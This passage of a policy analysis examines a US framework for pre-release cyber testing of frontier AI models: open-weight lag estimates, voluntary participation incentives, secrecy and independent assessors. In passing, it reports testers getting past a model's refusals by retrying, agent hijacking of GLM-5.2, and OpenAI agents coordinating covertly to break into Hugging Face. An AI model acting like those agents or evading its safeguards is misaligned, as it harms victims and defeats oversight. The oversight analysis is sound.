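Some of these entries would have to stay classified, but the officials the NSA Director consults could see all of them. The dissent would be especially useful to these officials because it would show whether more testing could help. A reviewer who doubts the measurement is asking for more tasks or better elicitation. More testing cannot settle the objection of a reviewer who accepts the measurement but not the pass mark, because that is a disagreement about how harmful a mistake would be.

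## What does the label miss if open-weight and foreign models fall outside it?

The White House framework of August 2026 covers only closed models, according to people who described it to Axios. Executive Order 14409 has no such limit, and officials have not publicly explained why they added one. The most likely reason is that the order's main remedy, early access, works only while a developer controls who can use its model. Once the weights are on the internet, everyone has access at the same time.

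That would explain leaving out models that are already public, but not models that an American company is about to publish. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. It could have given the government a copy in November, as the maker of a closed model might, but the reported definition would still have left Ergo out.

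The reported definition does not mention nationality. A Chinese company that keeps its weights private could therefore qualify, but it has little reason to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and the US government has no obvious way to force it to.

### What a developer gives up

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's directive in June, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor every user, ban those who misuse the model, improve its filters or withdraw it. The model may keep its trained refusals, but people with the weights can often remove them. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by trying again.

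CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model refused most requests on a set of 30 openly malicious cyber questions. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to write exploits without an obviously criminal purpose. CAISI tested the model with its trained refusals in place, so an attacker who removed them would encounter even fewer refusals.

In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) argues that most AI policy assumes there are only a few companies whose models the authorities can control, and that releases like Kimi K3 invalidate this assumption. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but he expects open models to bring a boom in entrepreneurship.

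### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open one and counting the time between their releases. Raschka did this with an index of general ability. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the best open model was then 93 days behind.

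Estimates of the lag vary a good deal. Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability at four months for the period since January 2026, while CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a combined index, while UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones.

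| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Average since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September | Trend across models | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |
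| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to do well on popular benchmarks, and that this had somewhat weakened its general ability. The starting date matters too. Raschka counts from public releases and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which the NSA would want to see.

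Open models had lagged in cyber capability by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In July, UK AISI warned that its new figure for the lag did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro now seems to have matched it. It performed about as well as Mythos 5, one of the two models that the Commerce Department put under export control in June. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the institute's hardest network.

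If open models continue to lag the frontier by four to seven months, one with the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical on 1 September, would arrive between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess based on a handful of releases.

Moonshot says it tried to limit the danger by cutting hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The British result suggests this was not enough to keep the model below the level of Mythos 5, perhaps because hacking skill comes largely from general coding skill, as it did with Mythos. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, and reports a score of 65.7% on a coding benchmark where Astra scored 58.2%.

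Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading closed models in July. Its weights were due out that month, so another well-funded group could have trained it further for hacking. A test of an open model therefore measures what it can do at release, and others may later make it more capable.

### Testing a model without its developer's consent

CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation to evaluate V4 Pro in April 2026. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It checked the set-up by reproducing the company's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

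CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five fields, so it could not pick the tests on which American models did best. Two used tasks that were not public: a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
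| PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Three mathematics benchmarks | 96–100% | 92–95% | 90–93% | 96–97% |
| Overall ability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro kept up in mathematics and came close in science, but fell far behind on hacking and on the two sets of unpublished tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher in overall ability, which gives it more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a task. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model matched American models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old.

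The hacking result is less certain than it appears in the table. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the challenges and gave each model a budget of one million weighted tokens. UK AISI allows 2.5 million or more, although the figures are not directly comparable because of the weighting. A larger budget might have raised all four scores.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in much the same way and published the results 22 days after the model's release. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the hacking challenges, compared with 66% for Mythos Preview. CAISI and UK AISI used different tasks but both found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the estimate more convincing.

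CAISI had also evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. UK AISI and CAISI started testing Kimi K3 before its weights were released, so they depended on Moonshot's hosting. Testers would have the same problem with any foreign model that stayed closed. CAISI does not seem to have published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Officials can quite easily measure an open model against a threshold after its release. The NSA could run its classified benchmarks on a secure network without the developer seeing the questions. But a bad result would come too late to stop people from downloading the model.

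### Arguments about the exclusion

Supporters of open models want to protect research and the freedom to build on other people's work. UK AISI acknowledges that users can run open models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research requires access to weights. Mozilla cites speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants. These are good reasons to leave most open models alone, but a cyber threshold set at the frontier would already do so, because most would fall far below it. Excluding open models makes a difference only for the few that might exceed the threshold.

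The competitive argument is about those few. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In May, before the order, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argued that required testing before release would slow American developers while foreign rivals carried on. Ergo was already 175 days behind, so another 30 days would have been a fairly small added delay.

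A developer of open models has more to fear from the release limits that might follow the review. Officials asked OpenAI to temporarily limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. A release limited to 20 partners isn't open, so a similar request to an open-model developer would mean not publishing the weights at all.

Others worry that testing only closed models will push users towards models that nobody has checked. If review delays a closed model, or its safeguards block legitimate security work, some customers may switch to an open one. There is little evidence so far that the framework has had this effect, and price is probably a stronger reason to switch. UK AISI calculated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

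The American government has published more about the Chinese models than about the American models it tests, so calling the Chinese models less tested is also odd. The results are mixed. None of the public attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent, but it was more vulnerable than American models to attacks tailored to it. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A proposal published in Just Security would apply a single testing standard to open and closed models, American and foreign. Its claim that no Chinese model would come close to passing seems too strong given the hijacking result, but whether one passed would depend on the standard.

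Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects the exclusion of open-weight models to give way to harsher limits. The administration accepted Fable 5's return because of its classifiers, but users can remove such protections from an open-weight model. He predicts that officials will start with indirect measures, such as tighter procurement rules and quiet pressure on the cloud companies that host open models. The best open models are mostly Chinese, which makes it easier for officials to present them as dangerous and as the product of theft.

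In September, a month after Leicht wrote, Mozilla reported that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. That is evidence against a sudden ban but not against the gradual pressure Leicht describes, which Kimi K3.1 Pro's results will probably increase. Pressure on hosts could have some effect because the largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each. But a criminal group could rent servers abroad, while an American hospital or university would probably have to comply. Leicht advises defenders of open models to study how to remove dangerous abilities in ways that are hard to reverse, though Moonshot's attempt suggests that this will be difficult.

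Another complaint is that the framework is secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the text for selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The large companies know what the government will ask for, and three of them commented on a draft. A start-up building its first powerful closed model has to guess, as does a company deciding whether to publish its weights, since that choice may determine whether the framework applies.

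This advantage is limited because the large companies also bear the delays, and an open developer outside the framework has no procedure to follow. Secrecy would matter much more if officials later extended the framework to open models, because the companies that helped shape the rules would be competing with the developers newly subject to them.

### What defenders can do in five months

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Most of that time would exist without any label. Suppose a fictional closed model, Heron, goes to trusted partners on 1 April and to the public on 1 May, and an equally capable open model appears on 1 October. The partners have six months to prepare, one of which comes from early access.

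Six months is enough for a software company to search its own code, write fixes and send them to customers. It also covers the usual 90 days for fixing a reported flaw, with about three months left for users to install the update. It is not enough to clear a backlog like the one Mythos created, because the main shortage is of people to check and fix flaws, and earlier access to a model doesn't add more of them. A hospital with old equipment may need even longer.

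A label therefore still helps even when an equally capable open-weight model can be expected to follow, but it mainly helps those who can repair their own software. It would help others more if the government announced each designation. A utility that is not a trusted partner would then know that it probably had less than a year before attackers could download a similar model. The announcement would not have to reveal the classified threshold.

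The open model also helps defenders once it is released, because a security firm can run it on its own computers without applying for vetted access or sending a client's code to an AI company.

### Open models under other laws

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. It also covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. The laws in California, New York and Illinois make no exception for open weights, and neither did the reporting duties in Biden's order.

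All of these schemes rely mainly on training compute, however, and Chinese developers have built strong models with comparatively little. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for Kimi K2.5, 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for GLM-4.7 and 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> for DeepSeek-V3.2. All three are below the European threshold and at less than 6% of the American one. Newer models may have used more. The European Commission could designate a model below its threshold, and it could test an open one by downloading it, as CAISI did. It could then fine the provider or order it to withdraw the model from the European market, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

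## Can a voluntary testing scheme be made credible?

A developer that defies the European Commission risks a fine. Executive Order 14409 has no penalties, so the American scheme works only if developers choose to take part and other people have reason to trust the results. Its credibility depends on four things:

- Developers submit models even when doing so costs them something.
- Testers can report bad news about a model, a company or their own methods.
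- Outsiders can check that officials followed the rules.
- The results change what happens to the model.

The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argued in May that the government needs no coercive power, because Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models for testing since 2024 and other leading laboratories had just joined them. But nothing public suggests that the two companies' earlier agreements ever delayed a launch, so they show that companies cooperate when testing burdens them little.

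### Why a company joins or stays out

A company may join to learn from government testers, who have secret knowledge that a developer can't buy. But officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a company could give the government access to its best model for a month and learn little.

A completed review could also help a company sell its model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests letting companies advertise that a model has been through the 30-day review. This would cost the government almost nothing, but customers might take "reviewed" to mean "safe", which the review does not establish. Advertising the review might not impress buyers abroad. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

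The government is a large customer too. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that big technology companies were pitching ideas in August to keep getting federal contracts. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic had already shown how much a company can lose by falling out with officials. But so far no public rule makes the review a condition of any contract.

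Concern about liability could lead a company to accept testing or to refuse it. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July, relies on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed them for short periods, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. They cover information sharing, and no published document extends them to model reviews. A developer might therefore worry that, after an attack, the government's findings would be used in court to prove it knew what its model could do. But a developer that had refused testing would also have to explain its refusal in court.

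Companies' best-documented motive for taking part is fear of something worse. OpenAI did not want the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 to become the long-term default but considered it the best way to reach a wider release, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The head of the export-control bureau later reminded companies that his bureau had tools it could use against those that did not take part, which is partly why the Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary in name only. Fear may persuade companies to submit their models, but it makes the scheme harder to check, because a company that joined out of fear of the Commerce Department is unlikely to complain publicly when officials break their own rules.

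Secrecy may also keep some companies out. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms the White House had not briefed might not opt in because they didn't know enough about what they would be joining. The companies that attended the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Participation is therefore probably lowest among newcomers whose models officials know least about.

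### When one developer waits and its rival does not

Suppose Larkfield has a rival, Pellworth, whose new model is as good as Heron and ready on the same day. Customers are about to sign contracts worth $300 million. If the two companies launch together, each wins $150 million. If one launches 30 days earlier, it wins $200 million and the other gets $100 million. If both wait, customers wait as well and split their business evenly. The review is worth $20 million to a company that submits, because testers find problems it can fix and the publicity is good.

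| | Pellworth submits | Pellworth stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield submits | Larkfield $170m, Pellworth $170m | Larkfield $120m, Pellworth $200m |
| Larkfield stays out | Larkfield $200m, Pellworth $120m | Larkfield $150m, Pellworth $150m |

Larkfield earns $30 million more by staying out, whatever Pellworth does, and the same is true for Pellworth. So both stay out and earn $150 million each, although each would have earned $170 million if both had submitted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

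Larkfield will submit only if:

*B* + *P* > *L*

In this example, *B* is what the review is worth to the developer ($20 million), *P* is the cost it expects for staying out (zero), and *L* is what it loses by launching after its rival ($50 million).

A short enough delay would make submitting worthwhile. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the delay, a ten-day delay would cost the developer about $17 million, less than the review is worth. A 13-day delay, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview, would cost about $22 million, slightly more than the review is worth. Officials can therefore make participation much more attractive by reviewing the model while the developer is still doing its own final checks.

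A federal contract open only to reviewed models would also work, if Larkfield expected to make more than $30 million from it. The threat of a shutdown could work too. A 10% chance that the government would shut down an unreviewed model, at a cost of $400 million, adds $40 million to *P* and brings the left side to $60 million. A binding rule would remove *L*, because Pellworth would have to wait too.

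The figures are invented, and real companies deal with the same officials again at the next launch, which gives them more reason to cooperate than this one-round game does. The example also assumes that officials would treat the two companies alike. If Larkfield's review took 30 days and Pellworth's took five, Larkfield would lose out even though both had submitted. Five Democratic U.S. senators asked six senior officials in a letter of 3 August how the administration would ensure consistent treatment of developers with comparable capabilities, and no public answer is known.

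### How much has to stay secret?

Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts one argument for a classified benchmark, which is that it stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps test answers out of training data. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) mentions that people have also defended withholding the whole framework on the grounds that it is still evolving.

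Neither argument justifies keeping much secret beyond the test itself. An agency can publish a dated version of an evolving document and replace it later, and the procedure contains few secrets an attacker could use. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the Daily Signal there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

Export controls are a useful precedent. De Mooy points out that for decades their rules have included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A company could tell whether a rule applied to it without learning how officials would judge its product. For hacking, the government might announce that a model qualifies if it can take over a simulated company network of a certain size without human help,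 but keep the actual test networks secret. This would tell attackers hardly anything, since companies already advertise similar results.

A developer could game a public threshold by training its model to score just below it. De Mooy would use any such threshold as a first screen, follow it with proper tests, and let officials update the criteria.

The senators argue that secrecy also harms security, because customers who can't predict when an American model might become unavailable may turn to Chinese ones. According to the letter, shares in one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June action against Anthropic, but the senators do not show that the action caused the rise. Their more concrete example is the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing the work. Those refusals came from the models'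 safeguards, so publishing the framework would not have prevented them.

### What the lawsuit has produced

Protect Democracy's lawsuit is the main attempt so far to make the rules public. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes them as only "very partly" revealing. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, the documents that identify trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

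On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused all of it on behalf of the four defendants. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that this came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of what it is holding back:

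| Records | Pages | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, the 2015 information-sharing law, internal deliberations and presidential communications |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications |
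| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law and confidential business information |

According to the index, the framework is seven pages long, so it can hardly contain detailed rules for every stage of a review. The only record the government identified on legal authority is a draft from before the order existed. Messages listed in the index show that officials were still clearing partners for early access in mid-September, ten weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, which suggests that the June practice continued in some form. However, the index does not name the models, so some of the messages may concern additional partners for Mythos 5.

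The national-security claim is hard to reconcile with the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts only properly classified information on those grounds. In August, the White House official who announced the framework described it as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or parts of it may always have been classified. The government also maintains that it cannot separate out even a few lines for release. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, told the Daily Signal that the cyber director's office and the agencies carrying out the order do not have executive privilege. If a court agreed, that would weaken the claim about presidential communications.

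No ruling on the refusal was known in early November. Even a win might come too late to be much use. Protect Democracy told the court that several rounds of models and decisions about partners would pass before an ordinary lawsuit ended, so the documents would describe an outdated process. Congress has no faster route so far. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators were still asking in October how much influence industry had over the text.

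### One judge, no appeal and no ending

Some complaints concern the order itself, so the text of the framework would not settle them. The order lets the NSA Director set the threshold and, on the broader reading, decide which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch a mistake. If the Director set the threshold too high, for instance, dangerous models would keep falling below it in the agency's own tests. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want to use the abilities it is judging.

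In the order's defence, the Director has to consult several other officials, and few other organisations in the country could judge a serious exploit as well as the NSA. Each additional reviewer might also leak the tasks. These are good reasons for the NSA to run the test, but weaker reasons for it to be the only body that sees the result.

De Mooy, who accepts that some review before release is reasonable, proposes judging any framework by five questions. The June order does poorly on most of them:

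| Question | What De Mooy wants | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of capability, a standard of evidence and a decision process | The order names cyber capability; the threshold and evidence are secret |
| How long can the review last? | A maximum period, then release by default | Up to 30 days of access, with no rule on what happens next |
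| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | Government and developer choose together, with no published criteria |
| What if the decision is wrong? | Written reasons, a way out of restriction and an appeal to another authority | None of these in the order |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction | No duty to publish |

Developers may need a way to appeal a designation, although the administration argues that they have nothing to appeal because a designation imposes no duty on them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was similarly relaxed when he told Senator Mark Warner that the order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The label can still have consequences. Officials held back GPT-5.6 by request, without an order that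 OpenAI could have challenged. A company also needs an appeal more when it doesn't know why officials decided as they did.

De Mooy would allow narrow redactions in the written reasons, which seems workable. Officials could tell Larkfield that Heron had exceeded the threshold for taking over networks without telling it which network they used. The senators wanted to know whether companies would be able to offer technical evidence, how long decisions would take, and what standard would apply in an emergency. Emergencies are difficult because officials can't wait for an appeal if a model is already helping people break into hospital networks, but they could restrict the model first and hear the company's objections within days.

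A developer that hears nothing by day 30 of the review is legally free to release its model, but it may not dare to. De Mooy would close this gap by requiring officials to finish with one of a few outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. If they missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The risk is that an overworked office could let a dangerous model through by being slow. Officials could still stop the model, but they would have to say which law they were using.

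The senators also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to change a model under threat of export controls, and how they record such requests. In June, officials applied much of this informal pressure by telephone. Without a record, neither a court nor an inspector general can tell whether a company changed its model voluntarily.

### CAISI's people

Testing rules need people to carry them out. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in June that officials had dismissed the risks and so had done "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", PYMNTS reported, citing Politico. His criticism may be partisan, but the order came together within weeks of Mythos, which left little time to recruit.

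Federal pay makes it harder to recruit testers. Most federal salaries stop just under $200,000 a year, and people who can judge a frontier model can earn several times that at the companies whose models they would be testing. In its proposal for a national AI laboratory, the Federation of American Scientists argues that a federally funded research and development center could compete with industry for these people because government pay scales don't bind it as tightly. An executive order can't appropriate money, so until Congress acts, agencies have to hire and pay testers out of their existing budgets. Anthropic's offer to lend the government staff and computing power would help with the shortage, but it would also make the testers depend on a company whose models they test.

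Collin Burns lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. It isn't clear whether officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. A director who can be removed that quickly has little protection when a test produces a result the White House or a powerful company dislikes. A fixed term, with removal only for stated reasons, would help, though making that binding would probably take a statute.

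Testers can publicly report bad results only if they are allowed to publish them. After officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) sent a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's role and did not object to testing itself. He argued that published findings help the many outside researchers and companies that evaluate models, citing CAISI's reports on weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which let American businesses avoid them.

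### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' main remedy, published in October, is for the Department of Defense to choose federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to assess models as third parties. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money and have no stake in whether a model is designated frontier-class.

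That makes them independent of the developers, but their independence from the government is more doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes such centres as able to offer "independent and objective" advice, but also as dependent on federal support and tied to a sponsoring agency for the long term. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and the NSA sponsors the computing centre on the list. An assessor whose next contract depends on the NSA may be reluctant to tell the agency that its threshold is wrong. A sponsor outside the department, such as Energy or Commerce, would reduce this problem, as would a rule that the assessor send its report to Congress's intelligence committees at the same time as to the Director.

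The federation takes FedRAMP as its model, the programme that checks whether cloud services are secure enough for federal agencies. An independent assessor examines each service, and the government decides whether to accept it. This division of labour would suit AI testing fairly well. Larkfield would give Heron to an FFRDC, which would run the classified tasks and report the results, and the NSA Director would decide on the basis of that report. If the Director disagreed with the assessor, there would at least be a record of the disagreement.

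However, FedRAMP gives companies an incentive to participate that the June order lacks. Federal agencies are supposed to use cloud services that have been through FedRAMP, so the voluntary programme is close to compulsory for companies that want government work. Copying its assessors without that incentive would improve the quality of the reviews but not increase participation.

Extra assessors also take time. The federation considers the added cost manageable because the centres already work under Defense contracts. But FedRAMP was slow enough that the government had to create a faster process, called 20x. In November Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first to win full certification under 20x at roughly the old "moderate" level, as Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. An assessor that started only when a model arrived would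 struggle to finish in 30 days, so the centres would need to build and rehearse their tests beforehand.

Accredited private firms could add testing capacity because they can pay market salaries and take on more staff when several models launch at once. FedRAMP already relies on such firms, and some AI testing companies have begun to work with the government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI, to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

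Private assessors have conflicts of interest. Meta, which makes frontier models, bought 49% of Scale AI, which evaluates them, in 2025. Even a firm with no such owner has a reason to please the developers that hire it. Accreditation can exclude firms with obvious ties and check that their staff are competent, but accredited firms will still want repeat business. It would be better for the government to assign the assessor and charge every developer the same fee. Few private firms have staff cleared for the NSA's tasks, so private assessors seem more useful for unclassified work, such as checking safeguards or confirming that the model on sale is the one the government tested.

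Other groups doubt that outside testing can work while companies decide how much access to allow. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other organisations argued in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want audits to be both independent and mandatory. These requirements address different problems, because an independent assessor cannot test a model it never receives, and making audits mandatory would not by itself make the assessor honest.

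### Who counts as a trusted partner

About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models in August, by De Mooy's account, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. In its refusal letter of 30 October, the government told Protect Democracy that the lists of partners come from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted. If so, officials may consider only organisations that are already customers. That system would favour a large bank over a volunteer who maintains widely used software but might never appear on any list.

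The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the directors of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. These criteria might cover whether the applicant maintains widely used software or runs an essential service, whether it can repair the flaws it finds, and whether it can keep the model secure. The volunteer would probably meet the first two and might need help with the third. Two banks doing the same work would also get the same decision, which matters because a month of early access is a commercial advantage.

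Published criteria could attract more applicants than the scheme can safely admit, since each new partner is another place from which someone could steal access. Officials could limit the number of partners and still publish how they rank applicants. Whether to name the partners is harder to decide, because attackers could use a list to choose which accounts to target. There is a reasonable case for publishing the criteria and the total number of partners but withholding some names.

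### What officials could publish

The senators asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex. Intelligence agencies often report to Congress this way, and the format would suit designations too. For Heron, the public part could give the dates of the review, the kind of ability that led to the designation and any conditions Larkfield accepted. The annex would hold the tasks, the scores and any disagreement among reviewers. Cleared members of Congress and an inspector general could then compare the two parts and object if the public one was misleading. The order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, as Hickok complained in June. Adding both would reveal very little secret information.

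Yearly totals would reveal less about any one company. Suppose officials reported that they had reviewed 14 models, designated nine, taken 19 days on average and asked for a delay in two cases. Outsiders could see whether reviews stayed within 30 days on average and whether a result ever changed a launch, but not whether the nine designations were correct. The totals would also protect confidentiality less than they seem to, because there are so few frontier developers that journalists would quickly work out which two launches the officials had delayed.

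An agency can also fail to report. De Mooy proposes that a missed report should trigger a notice to Congress or an inspector general, and that repeated failures should end the programme unless Congress renews it. Starting with the notice alone seems better, because ending the programme would be a severe response to late reports and might suit a company that wanted the reviews to stop.

### What outside access can establish

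Private evaluators have already published quickly about dangerous AI behaviour. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company invited two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, with about 700 taking part in the attack. They published their account on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. Protect Democracy cites this in its complaint to argue that secrecy is holding back safety work, since evaluators can't tell whether the government's framework tests for the same kind of failure.

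The transcripts let the evaluators work out how the agents had coordinated, which an outsider could hardly have done from press accounts. But readers who can't see the transcripts have to trust the evaluators' description. The investigation also depended on an invitation from OpenAI, and a company with more to hide might not have sent one.

Reconstructing an event from its records is also easier than judging what a model might do in future. An outside assessor of the NSA's tests could establish which version of a model officials tested, whether they counted every attempt, and whether they applied the same pass mark to Larkfield as to Pellworth. But the assessor could not promise that the tests had revealed everything the model can do, because its own results would be subject to the same measurement errors as the NSA's.

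METR and Redwood published their own account of the attack instead of leaving it to OpenAI. An FFRDC working for the Department of Defense would need a contract that lets it do the same, or at least lets it publish an unclassified statement of whether it agreed with the Director. Otherwise, outsiders could not tell whether a silent assessor had found nothing wrong or had to keep quiet.

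## What would binding designation look like?

A binding law would require developers to submit models for testing, and it could let officials keep a model off the market. Congress had three serious bills of this kind in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

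| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | House bill, revised in November | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December |
| Who tests | Independent private organisations | Independent private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
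| Release | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Forbidden until the government approves it | Model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unpassed bills then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control, and the president could veto them. House leaders had shown little urgency. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached a full House vote.

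Some lawmakers want more modest steps, such as writing CAISI into statute or funding federal testbeds, where agencies can try out AI systems. These steps would make CAISI harder to abolish and give testers better equipment, but wouldn't by themselves require a developer to hand over a model.

### When the review is late

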